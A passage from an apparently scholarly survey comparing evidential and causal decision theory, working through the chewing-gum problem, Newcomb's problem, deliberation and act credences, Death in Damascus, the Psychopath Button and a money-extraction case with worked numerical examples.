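The mathematics shows that an evidential deliberator need not get stuck at a tie, but Huttegger assumes, rather than proves, that thinking makes her act uninformative. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that the two theories agree on gum, since an evidential agent whose act gives her no evidence about her genes uses the same probabilities as a causal agent.

Jeffrey's later view of deliberation is nearly the opposite. In *Decision*, Jeffrey expects the probabilities of states given acts to stay constant in a genuine decision, and treats that constancy as the sign that an agent regards her act as promoting the state. Each option's desirability then stays constant too, so she doesn't need ratifiability. If the gum-chewer kept her credences of 0.9 and 0.1 fixed in this way, she would prefer to abstain throughout her deliberation. Jeffrey avoids that result because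 he doesn't regard hers as a genuine decision, but Huttegger thinks she still has a choice to make.

### When the route matters

Khan asks when it matters how the two credences become equal. Her test compares points of independence, where the agent's act gives her no evidence about the state, with points where she is indifferent between her options. If no point is of both kinds, every route to independence ends on the same side of indifference, and so with the same choice. This holds in Newcomb's problem, because the agent is indifferent when taking one box would raise her credence in the million by exactly 0.001 compared with taking both, and at independence the difference is zero.

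Gum doesn't quite fit Khan's general table for Newcomb's problem, which gives the dominant option the same advantage in both states, while gum helps carriers more than non-carriers. But one can run her test on it. With *q*₁ and *q*₀ as the credences in the gene given chewing and given abstaining, the agent is indifferent when

0.81*q*₁ − 0.88*q*₀ = 0.03

If the two credences were equal, they would both have to be about −0.43, which is impossible. So however the agent reaches independence, she will chew. For the agent with the five-point dislike of gum, the right-hand side is −0.02, and the two sets meet at a credence of 2/7. She will chew if her credences settle above that value and abstain if they settle below it. For example, she chews if they meet halfway, at 0.5, but abstains if thinking about her leaning towards abstaining pulls both down to 0.1. EDT doesn't determine which of these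 should happen.

Khan's own example of a failure is Death in Damascus, a problem in which staying in a city or fleeing it each looks worse as soon as the agent leans that way. Khan thinks the most reasonable route is the one on which both credences move equally towards their average. On that route, the agent becomes certain of one option or the other, depending on where she starts, unless she starts exactly at indifference. One sophisticated form of CDT instead recommends fleeing with a probability of 0.474. Khan finds that an evidential deliberator could reach that figure only if her credences and her leanings changed at exactly the right relative speeds, which seems forced. So the model brings the theories together on the chewing-gum problem and Newcomb's problem, but not in general.

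### Hidden influences and perfect correlations

Deliberation may also fail to bring the two credences together at all. Huttegger admits that it may cycle without producing new information, and that an agent may believe the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. For Huttegger, an agent acts with integrity when her choice rests only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. An agent who expects her act to remain informative after she has learned all she can about her attitudes doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, because she thinks something else also influences her choice. Huttegger limits his claim of agreement accordingly. The gum-chewer needs to close most of the gap between the two credences, but not all of it.

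Lewis complains that this leaves out people with imperfect self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, since its followers have to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. This is a fair general point about idealization, but it helps less with the gum problem, which specifies all the causal knowledge the agent needs but not how well she knows herself. Although Huttegger also remarks that a causal agent who lacks integrity may choose correctly for the wrong reasons, such an agent would still get the gum's protection.

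Skyrms describes a case in which deliberation could not remove the correlation, however well the agent knew herself. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts she will choose and arranges for her to receive 1 for the first act or 2 for the second if the prediction is right. She is certain that the demon is right, so she has zero credence that she will take the first act when the demon has predicted the second. If she later raised that credence, a clever bettor could exploit the change to take money from her for sure. EDT therefore values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout her deliberation. But if she becomes certain that she will take the first act, CDT values them at 1 and 0. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous way of deliberating makes the two theories agree from every starting point, though he allows that a defender might rule out such extreme credences for ideal agents.

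The gum-chewer would be in the same position if she were certain that everyone who chews has the gene and nobody who abstains does. Her risk would then be 89% if she chewed and 11% if she abstained, and reflecting on her tentative decision could not coherently change either figure. In the population described earlier, one chewer in ten lacks the gene, so her credences could coherently change.

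## Why does a causal agent need to know her decision in advance?

An evidential agent has to know a good deal about herself before she will chew gum, while a causal agent will chew it regardless of what she believes about herself. In the last part of his paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky argues that the causal agent needs self-knowledge too. If she doesn't know which option she will take, he claims, she will make false predictions about its results and may accept bets that she is almost sure to lose.

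### The third button

His example is Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor has put the million in the opaque box on 63 of the last 100 occasions. A causal agent knows that her choice can't change what is in the box, so she might have a credence of 0.63 that the million is there, whichever option she considers. She then expects to get $631,000 on average from taking both boxes, with a 63% chance of $1,001,000 and a 37% chance of $1,000. But when she takes both boxes she finds only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw that she would.

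Her mistake concerns the option she actually takes, so experience could correct it. If the box has a 63% chance of being full, she has a 37% chance of finding it empty. If it is always empty for people who take both, she is certain to find it empty, which makes that result about 2.7 times as likely. If she played ten rounds and found the box empty every time, the evidence would favor "always empty" by about 21,000 to 1.

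So far the mistake has cost her nothing, since taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 at any credence. Yudkowsky therefore adds a third button, which takes both boxes and also stakes $100, at 5-for-1, on the opaque box being full. If she wins she gets $500 back, a profit of $400. With her credence at 0.63, she values the bet at

0.63 × $400 − 0.37 × $100 = $215

and prefers the third button to simply taking both boxes. Now suppose she foresees that she will take both boxes, and knows that the predictor fills the opaque box for only one in a hundred people who do so. The bet is then worth

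0.01 × $400 − 0.99 × $100 = −$95

She presses a button only once and can't take it back, so if she does the second calculation after pressing, it will be too late to change her bet.

An equation in Neal's paper helps explain why 0.63 was wrong. If the predictor is right about 99% of people, whichever option they take, the agent's credence in the million should be 0.99 times her credence that she will take one box, plus 0.01 times her credence that she will take both. To get 0.63, she must be about 63% confident that she will take one box. That is a strange thing for a causal agent to believe about herself, though it may be a fair estimate for the hundred people who played before her.

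### The same mistake with gum

Let *p* be the gum-chewer's act credence for chewing. Suppose that, as in the population, her credence in the gene is 0.9 given that she chews and 0.1 given that she abstains. Her overall credence in the gene is then

P(gene) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

and her forecasts of her risk of death are

if she chews: 0.08 + 0.81(0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 0.161 + 0.648*p*

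if she abstains: 0.11 + 0.88(0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 0.198 + 0.704*p*

Chewing is better by 0.037 + 0.056*p*, which is positive for every *p*, so she can make the right decision about gum without knowing *p*. But she needs to know *p* to forecast her risk of death accurately, and she may rely on that forecast for other decisions, such as how much life insurance to buy. In the population, 80.9% of chewers die, and her forecast for chewing equals that figure only when *p* is 1. At *p* = 0.5 the forecast is 48.5%, which is right for people who decide by flipping a coin but much too low for someone who is about to choose gum. Her forecast for abstaining matches the 19.8% death rate observed among abstainers only when *p* is 0.

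They can also cost her money straight away. Suppose she has a third option, which is to chew gum and also bet that she lacks the gene. The bet wins her $2 if she lacks it and loses her $1 if she has it. She would like the money, but not enough to give up any of the gum's protection for it. The bet is worth

2(0.9 − 0.8*p*) − (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 1.7 − 2.4*p*

| Act credence for chewing (*p*) | Credence in the gene | Risk if she chews | Risk if she abstains | Value of the bet |
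|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 16.1% | 19.8% | +$1.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 32.3% | 37.4% | +$1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 48.5% | 55% | +$0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 64.7% | 72.6% | −$0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 80.9% | 90.2% | −$0.70 |

At *p* = 0.5, chewing with the bet looks like the best of the three options. But if all 5,000 chewers made the bet, the 4,500 carriers would lose $4,500 in total and the other 500 would win $1,000, an average loss of 70 cents per chewer. Making the bet requires chewing, but it looks attractive only to someone who is less than about 71% confident that she will chew.

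If somebody offered her the bet after she had started chewing, she would turn it down. In some problems the timing makes an even bigger difference. Neal discusses one of Ahmed's, called Newcomb insurance, in which the agent chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. The opaque box holds $100 or nothing, and the transparent box is empty. Betting that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Once she has chosen her boxes, a causal agent who thinks the predictor is more than 75% reliable will bet that the prediction was right. But if she compares complete plans in advance, she will reject every plan that includes that bet. Taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was right brings her $25 whatever the prediction was, while taking one box and betting that it was wrong brings her $75. Taking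 one box and betting that the prediction was right always brings her $50 less than taking both and betting that it was wrong. (Which of the two remaining plans she prefers depends on what she expects to do, a kind of instability that gum doesn't have.)

### Why the evidential value doesn't depend on p

An evidential agent would refuse the bet on the gene, however likely she thought she was to chew. If she chews, she expects it to bring her 2 × 0.1 − 0.9, a loss of 70 cents. Her credence that she will chew cancels out of the calculation:

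P(gene | chew) = P(gene and chew) / P(chew) = 0.9*p* / *p* = 0.9

So she forecasts a risk of 80.9% from chewing whether she thinks she is 1% or 99% likely to chew. (The fraction is undefined at *p* = 0.) *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes the general point that EDT needs only the probabilities of states given acts, not their unconditional probabilities. Those conditional probabilities may shift as the agent thinks, as in Huttegger's model of deliberation. Her forecasts then change because the act has become better or worse evidence, not because she has become more or less likely to perform it.

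EDT therefore gives an agent who is typical of the population an accurate forecast for whichever option she takes. But a chewer who switched to abstaining would still raise her own risk, so the forecasts' accuracy doesn't show that she should take the option with the better one.

The causal forecast for chewing agrees with the evidential one at *p* = 1 for a general reason. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco (2025) considers versions of CDT that use conditionals about what would happen. She shows that once an agent has learned that she performed an act, her credence that some state would result from it equals the probability of that state given the act. For someone who knows that she is chewing, "if I chewed, I would die" is true just when "I will die" is true. Fusco presents the result as a problem for the debate between the two theories. In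 the gum case, however, they still disagree about the option the agent doesn't take. At *p* = 1, the causal agent thinks abstaining would carry a risk of 90.2%, while the evidential agent puts it at 19.8%.

### A causal agent's reply

CDT doesn't have to endorse the third button. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes rating options from acting on the ratings. A causal agent should always rate her options using her current credences. But she should act on the ratings only when those credences incorporate all her evidence about what her options would cause, including any relevant evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce thinks CDT "has always implicitly assumed" this. He adds that the ratings must be consistent with her being confident that she will do whatever maximizes her expected utility.

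At *p* = 0.5, chewing with the bet comes out best for the gum-chewer. But if she is confident that she will take the best option, she should be confident that she will chew. Her act credence therefore rises to nearly 1, her credence in the gene rises to nearly 0.9, and the bet becomes a bad one. Chewing without the bet is now best. Since this still means chewing, her credences don't change again, and she can act. By the same reasoning, the causal agent in Newcomb's problem moves from the third button to simply taking both boxes.

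A causal agent needs very little insight into herself to predict her choice. Chewing is better at every *p*, so if she can do the arithmetic, she can predict that she will chew without asking herself whether she craves gum. She only has to be more than about 71% confident that she will chew in the gum bet, and more than about 81% confident that she will take both boxes in the case of Yudkowsky's third button. "Knowing her decision in advance" therefore somewhat overstates the requirement, since a reasonable estimate is enough.

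How her act credence should affect her credence in the gene is less clear. Joyce describes two policies. On free updating, the agent keeps her credences in the gene given each act fixed, and this produces the formula 0.1 + 0.8*p*. On constrained updating, she instead keeps fixed how likely carriers and non-carriers are to chew. With the population's figures, that gives

P(gene) = (*p* − 0.1) / 0.8

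Someone who updates in this way can never be more than 90% confident that she will chew, and at 90% she is certain that she has the gene. Joyce is inclined towards constrained updating, at least in a related case about a brain lesion, but says he has no principled argument against free updating. The choice between them doesn't affect whether the agent should chew, but on constrained updating the bet turns bad at a *p* of about 0.63 instead of 0.71.

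Neither policy seems right for someone who chews only because she has worked out that chewing is safer. Since the arithmetic is the same for carriers and non-carriers, her confidence that she will chew may not be evidence about her genes. If so, her credence in the gene should stay at 0.5, her forecast of 48.5% was correct, and the bet is worth taking. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor also foresees causal agents' choices well.

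### Trying the other option once

Joyce's reply deals with the bets, but it relies on conditions that don't appear in CDT's formula for expected utility. An evidentialist can't easily object to this, because the metatickle defence also requires the agent to take account of everything she can learn by deliberating. Yudkowsky's further objection concerns the option the agent doesn't take.

A causal agent who foresees that she will take both boxes expects $1,000 from doing so and nothing from taking only one. Yudkowsky invites her to try taking one box, "just one time for curiosity". The predictor would foresee the experiment, and she would find a million dollars. To predict this result, she would have to change both forecasts as soon as she planned the experiment, to $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. Yudkowsky objects that we don't let physicists switch to a rival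 theory's predictions when they hear that someone plans an unusual experiment. An agent who follows timeless decision theory wouldn't need to switch, because she already expects a million dollars from taking one box.

He also gives the causal agent's answer, which is that in a proper test some outside force, unknown to the predictor, would press the one-box button for her. She would then find the box empty, as she predicted. This seems fair, because her forecast was about what would happen if she took one box with its contents as they are, and a free choice that the predictor can foresee is evidence that the contents are different. Physicists, too, change their predictions when they learn that someone has set up the apparatus differently. But her answer means that she can't check her forecast for the other option by choosing it, and Yudkowsky is right that people ordinarily find out what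 an action would do by taking it.

In Yudkowsky's version where abscesses are unpleasant but not fatal, a causal agent who chews gum could test her belief that abstaining is worse for her. If she gave up gum for a few months out of curiosity, her genes would stay the same, so she would get more abscesses than before, whether or not she was a carrier. This would support her belief without requiring her to adopt anyone else's predictions beforehand.

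### Can she predict a choice she is still making?

Joyce's reply requires a causal agent to have an act credence while she deliberates. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a long debate about whether someone can assign a probability to her own action while treating it as a live option. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that she can't, and Isaac Levi later took the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

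Wlodek Rabinowicz's 2002 paper *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* examines two of their arguments. One is that act credences are futile because an agent cannot use them in choosing. That is true of the plain choice between chewing and abstaining, but the bet on the gene seems to be a counterexample. A causal agent should want the bet if her *p* is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. Spohn might answer that the agent can tell the bet is bad from her credence in the gene given that she chews. But if she uses that credence for the bet and not for the choice between chewing and abstaining, she is already assuming that she will chew.

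The other argument concerns betting. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, sets it out in detail. Applied to gum, it runs:

1. The agent prefers chewing to abstaining.
2. Somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she chews.
3. She should be willing to pay any price up to $1, since she can buy the ticket and then chew.
4. Her fair betting rate for chewing is therefore 1, and if betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will chew.
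5. If she is certain that she will chew, abstaining is not a serious possibility for her, and so it is not one of her options.
6. Her only option is then the best one, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out.

Levi concludes that the agent shouldn't assign probabilities to her options. He admits that she could coherently have some kind of credence about them, as long as she never used it to calculate expected values, but he thinks such credences would be useless.

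### What a bet on one's own choice measures

The argument depends on the fourth step, which equates betting rates with credences. A ticket that pays $1 if she chews is in effect a $1 reward for chewing. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, list what an agent stands to gain from each combination of accepting or refusing such a bet and performing or not performing the act. The same can be done for gum, with a ticket that costs 90 cents:

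| | Chews | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | Value of chewing + $0.10 | Value of abstaining − $0.90 |
| Refuses it | Value of chewing | Value of abstaining |

The table doesn't include her act credence. She should buy the ticket and chew whether she first thought it 5% or 95% likely that she would chew. Her willingness to buy therefore shows what she prefers, and a large enough reward for abstaining could change what she does. So the bet can't measure how confident she was that she would chew. Levi takes the bet to show that an agent with act credences would have to be certain of her choice, but this follows only if credences and betting rates are the same thing, as he assumes.

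Rabinowicz draws the more modest conclusion that probabilities and betting rates are less closely connected than they seem. Joyce similarly holds that act credences are coherent but hard to measure. Rabinowicz also objects that an agent with any doubt about whether she would chew would be wary of paying a dollar for the ticket, since she could at best break even. Levi replies that buying the ticket and chewing is, by hypothesis, one of her options, so she can't doubt that she would carry it out if she chose it. An agent who has such doubts can bet on her own behavior as an outsider would, but in his view she isn't deliberating about it. Levi's reply answers Rabinowicz's objection but doesn't show that a betting rate of 1 is a degree of belief.

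In the gum problem, we can better measure her act credence with a bet on the gene. She can't affect her genes, so a ticket that pays $1 if she carries the gene is an ordinary bet. If she will pay at most 50 cents for it, her credence in the gene is 0.5, and by the formula her act credence for chewing is also 0.5. If she will pay at most 82 cents, her credence in the gene is 0.82 and her act credence for chewing is 0.9. This works only if chewing is evidence of the gene for her and we know how strong that evidence is.

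Levi uses the same connection in the opposite direction. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's credences about the prediction, together with her credences about it given each option, imply probabilities for her options. So if she can't have probabilities for her options, she can't have the credences about the prediction that causal decision theory needs. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem and doesn't set the theories against each other. He thinks the theories that survive are those that evaluate an option only by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. With the population's figures for gum, these theories would recommend abstaining.

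For gum, at least, Levi's ban on act credences seems too strict. Before the agent thought about whether to chew, she could have said how likely she was to carry the gene. On Levi's view, she has to give up that opinion when she starts deliberating, along with any opinion about how likely she is to die of an abscess. Alan Hájek rejects the ban in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He answers arguments for it from agency and betting, among others, and suggests many theoretical uses for act credences. He also connects the dispute with the broader question of whether a rational person's credences can have gaps. Here, a gap in the agent's credences about chewing would leave gaps in her credences about her genes and her survival.

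A causal agent who accepted the ban would still chew gum, because chewing is better whatever her credence that she has the gene. But she could not value the bet, which could be worth anything from a gain of $1.70 to a loss of 70 cents.

Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the idea that deliberation crowds out prediction as the claim that it isn't rational for an agent to consider evidence or predictions about what she is likely to do while she is deciding. This is easier to believe than the claim that she has no credences about her options, but the bet seems to count against it too. If her chewing is evidence that she has the gene, a causal agent who refuses to consider that she will probably chew loses 70 cents on average.

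### What she may ignore

In a 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote at length, Joyce agrees with Levi that it is always fallacious to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should." The gum-chewer can avoid this fallacy by reasoning that she will probably chew, so she probably has the gene, and the bet is therefore a bad one. She treats her act credence as evidence about her genes, not as a reason to chew. However, Joyce also suggests in the 2002 paper that act credences should be kept out of every calculation of expected utility, which would rule out the formula 0.161 + 0.648*p*. His 2009 position is better here because it lets an act credence count whenever it bears on what the options would cause.

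In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argued that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. An agent's beliefs about what she is about to do, he argued, are so closely tied to the causes of her doing it that she can create evidence stronger than any earlier correlation. He therefore held that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore the evidence she already has about what she is likely to do, a principle he calls the evidential autonomy thesis.

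This principle can be reconciled with Joyce's later demand that the agent use all her relevant evidence, if she may set aside old evidence about which option she will choose but not the new evidence that her deliberation provides. Suppose a woman hasn't touched gum for ten years. Her record is good evidence that she will abstain today. If she decides to chew, the decision is better evidence that she will chew, and she can disregard her record when predicting what she will do. Her record is still evidence about her genes, and perhaps her new decision is too.

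Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. They trace Levi's side to Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s defined degrees of belief by the bets a person would accept. Ramsey regarded a present action as something the agent can make true, rather than something she is trying to find out. On this view, she acquires a belief about what she will do only once she has formed an intention. Joyce describes the growing intention as a belief that makes itself true. Liu and Price also point out that whether an agent can have act credences depends on what counts as an agent. If a digital assistant on her phone estimated from her shopping history how likely she was to buy gum, then she and the phone together would have an act credence, even if she had none of her own.

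They find a point of agreement despite the different vocabulary, and they explain it with the philosopher Richard Moran's idea of transparency. Someone who asks herself whether she believes it is raining will normally think about the weather, not about her own mind. Similarly, someone who asks herself whether she will chew gum will normally consider whether chewing is a good idea. She could also answer as an observer would, by studying her past behavior, but she does not use that method when she deliberates.

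A causal agent can handle the bet even if she accepts Ramsey's view. Liu and Price allow that when she deliberates in several steps, the intentions she forms can give her credences about her own acts. The gum-chewer can first settle that she will chew, since that is better with or without the bet. She can then use her belief that she will chew to decide about the bet, before she commits herself to either option. So Yudkowsky's argument requires only that she make the choice in more than one step, not that she predict it before she has thought about it.

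Levi would still object to her being certain that she will chew while abstaining remains an option. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) argues that such certainty doesn't prevent an agent from deciding. Hieronymi imagines someone whose best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. She trusts the friend's judgment and so believes that she will, but she doesn't yet find the reasons decisive and still has to make up her mind. She need not forget the prediction while deciding, and finding that her friend was right may only strengthen her trust in it.

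Hieronymi thinks people confuse being certain about an outcome with being unable to affect it. In one example, a patient has a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient decides. The patient is uncertain about the illness but has nothing to decide about it. Similarly, the gum-chewer doesn't know whether she has the gene and can't change it. But she can decide whether to chew. She may be almost sure that she will, but only because she expects to decide to.

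## What happens when the causal verdict depends on what the agent expects to do?

CDT's recommendation about gum doesn't depend on whether the agent expects to chew, because gum helps carriers and non-carriers alike. Her expectations affect only her forecasts and her view of a side bet. Suppose instead that gum raised carriers' risk by ten percentage points and lowered everyone else's by ten. If *p* is her credence that she will chew, then on the population's figures chewing would lower her risk by 8 − 16*p* points. If she expected to abstain, she would think she probably lacked the gene, so chewing would look safer, but if she expected to chew, she would think she probably had it, and abstaining would look safer. Philosophers call this decision instability, and much of the recent criticism of CDT rests on it.

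### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper brought the standard example into decision theory in 1978. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tells the story, a man runs into Death at a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

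Death is a very good predictor, and he has already settled where he will be. Khan gives the traveller, Tereza, 10 units of utility for surviving and charges her 1 for the journey:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Neither row dominates. If Death is right 99% of the time, Tereza's causal expected utilities depend on how likely she thinks she is to flee:

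| Act credence for fleeing | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whichever city she settles on, the other looks better by at least 8.8. (Khan puts the balancing point at 0.474, but that figure fits a table in which dying in Aleppo is worth 0 instead of −1.) An evidential agent doesn't have this problem. She values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so she stays.

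Gibbard and Harper thought CDT was right to leave Tereza unsettled, since neither choice is ratifiable. That is easier to accept here than in a case with an obviously sensible option, because Tereza will almost certainly die whatever she does. But the 4.5 in the middle row is misleading because it reflects a roughly even chance of escaping. If Death can foresee her final decision, she escapes only one time in a hundred.

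### Oyster or sea urchin?

An agent's expectations about their own choice can also be self-supporting. Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, imagines a gene that causes a horrible death and makes people very likely to choose oyster ice cream over sea urchin ice cream. People without the gene tend to choose sea urchin. Everyone with the gene enjoys oyster and dislikes sea urchin, and everyone without it has the opposite tastes, with equal strength. Both flavours are unfamiliar to you, you will taste only one of them, once, and you can't tell in advance which you would like.

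Your background information gives you a 3/4 chance of having the gene. If a pleasant taste is worth 1 and an unpleasant one −1, oyster has an expected value of 0.5 under CDT and sea urchin −0.5. These values leave out the horrible death, which subtracts the same amount from both. So CDT recommends oyster. EDT recommends sea urchin, because choosing it would be a sign that you lack the gene.

Pruss doubts the causal answer. If you choose oyster, you will think you probably have the gene, so you will be glad you chose it. You will also be glad if you choose sea urchin, because you will then think you probably don't have the gene. Pruss takes this to suggest that neither choice is wrong.

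CDT's preference for oyster depends on how confident you already are that you will choose it. Suppose your credence in the gene is 0.9 if you choose oyster and 0.1 if you choose sea urchin. An overall credence of 3/4 then implies that you are already 81% confident of choosing oyster. As you become certain, oyster's value rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But if you had started out less than 50% confident, sea urchin would have looked better, and its value would have risen to 0.8 as you became certain of choosing it. Similarly, a causal agent who dislikes gum enough to accept five extra points of risk to avoid it should chew if her credence that she will chew is above about 23%, and abstain if it is below.

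Pruss proposes that an option is permissible if CDT would permit it given the credences you would have if you chose it. This rule is very close to Skyrms's version of ratifiability. The rule permits both flavours, and it gives the causal answer in Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem. It permits nothing in Death in Damascus, a result that Pruss admits is weird. Pruss also says that an option is required if no alternative is permissible. Read literally, that would require Tereza both to stay and to flee.

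### The Psychopath Button

Andy Egan's Psychopath Button case (2007) is harder for causal agents to dismiss, because most people think they know the right answer. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

To illustrate Egan's story with numbers, suppose not pressing is worth 0, while pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is. Suppose also that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.02 if he doesn't.

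| Act credence for pressing | Credence that he is a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | +7.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −40.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −89 |

Under EDT, pressing has a value of −89 throughout, so an evidential agent does not press the button. CDT's verdict depends on which version Paul follows.

Suppose Paul judges only by his current credences. He thinks well of himself and doesn't expect to press, so pressing is worth 7.8 and he presses. Pressing wouldn't make him a psychopath, so the calculation leaves out the evidence it would give that he is one. Bales (2020) sets out Egan's objection with a variant about androids. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT, but its abstract (2019) grants that the theory recommends a seemingly absurd act that almost certainly results in death.

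Joyce requires a causal agent to take account of all her relevant evidence, which rules out this quick answer. As soon as Paul leans towards pressing, he has new evidence about himself that makes pressing look worse, and leaning away makes it look better again. If he changes his mind gradually, he ends up about 8% confident that he will press, and he then values the two options equally.

Causal theorists disagree about what happens next. Khan explains that Skyrms's agent can choose only pure acts, so she is undecided at such a point. Arntzenius treats the balance as a mixed decision, which in Paul's case means pressing with a probability of about 0.08. Joyce also allows a mixed act if the agent has a suitable chance device, but in a 2012 paper he holds that someone who has reached the balance may pick either option, since both are then equally good. Schwarz denies that CDT tells Paul to decide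 to press. He thinks a rational causal agent would become undecided about the button and unsure whether he was a psychopath.

### What happens at the balancing point

Critics can answer that none of this rules out pressing. If Paul may pick either option, he may press the button. If he follows the mixed decision, he presses about one time in twelve. On the figures above, each press has an expected loss of 89, so he loses about 7 on average, which he could have avoided by not pressing.

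Whether this answer works depends on how Paul breaks the tie. If psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up pressing from a state of indecision, then pressing is evidence that he is a psychopath, and the loss is real. If he tosses a suitably weighted coin and obeys it, pressing gives him no new evidence, so his credence that he is a psychopath stays at 0.09. Pressing is then a fair gamble, and even an evidential agent with that credence would be indifferent. Defenders of CDT have a much stronger case if Paul uses the coin, but they have to explain why he should. With his credences held fixed, the causal value of tossing the coin lies between the values of pressing and not pressing, so he never has a reason to prefer it to both.

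Where deliberation ends can also depend on how the agent changes her mind. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with three boxes, from which the agent takes one:

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Takes green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Takes transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

An agent who begins with equal credences in the three predictions favours red. If she jumps to being certain of red, green looks best. If she then jumps to being certain of green, transparent looks best, and she stops there. But if she adjusts her credences gradually, she ends up two-thirds confident of red and one-third confident of green. She then values each at £110 and does not prefer transparent to either. A rule that requires only that she deliberate until her credences settle allows both outcomes.

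Schwarz prefers to accept only the best of the states in which an agent could settle, by some measure of goodness. This doesn't help Paul, who has only one such state, but it does give an answer in Pruss's case of the two flavours. Counting the horrible death, the state of having settled on sea urchin is far better, because the agent is then probably free of the gene. If expected utility is the measure of goodness, the rule has her choose sea urchin for the sake of good news about her genes, which is the kind of choice causal theorists criticize EDT for recommending. A causal theorist could compare the states without counting whatever her choice doesn't affect, but the two flavours would then tie at 0.8, and the rule would again not determine which to choose.

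Others deny that Egan's case is a counterexample. Bales argues that the objection fails if an agent's options are intentions and a popular account of intentions, roughly Michael Bratman's, is correct. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that some of our reluctance to press may be risk aversion. If Paul dislikes risk so much that he would refuse even a 2% chance of death in return for a world without psychopaths, he can settle firmly on not pressing. But someone who doesn't mind ordinary risks of that size may still feel that pressing is mad because, as Egan says, anyone who presses is probably a psychopath.

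Ahmed favours EDT, but in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) he argues that if Newcomb's problem and its relatives haven't already refuted CDT, Egan's cases don't refute it either, and that they add nothing new to the case against it. However, one difference seems to matter. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent can defend taking both boxes by dominance, since both boxes are better than one whatever the predictor did. Paul can't defend pressing this way, because pressing is worse than not pressing if he is a psychopath.

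### An offer of two boxes

A critic of causal decision theory can argue from monetary losses instead of intuitions. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75.

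Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents. An evidential agent avoids this loss by buying nothing.

A causal agent has credences *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Each box is full unless she predicted he would buy it, so his credence that box 1 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂, and his credence that box 2 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₁. The two sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he buys because he expects to gain at least 50 cents.

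In the third-button bet on Newcomb's problem, the causal agent could protect herself by foreseeing that she would take both boxes. Foresight doesn't protect the buyer, because his preferences move with his expectations:

| What he expects to do | Expected gain from box 1 | Expected gain from box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | At least $1.25 |
| Buy box 2 | At least $1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | At least $1.25 | At least $1.25 |
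| Buy either box, with equal probability | At least $0.50 | At least $0.50 |

If the agent expects to buy box 1, he prefers box 2, and if he then expects to buy box 2, he prefers box 1 again. If he decides to buy neither, both boxes seem worth more than they cost. If he deliberates until his credences settle, he considers himself equally likely to choose either box, but he still wants to buy one. He agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty only after he has paid for it.

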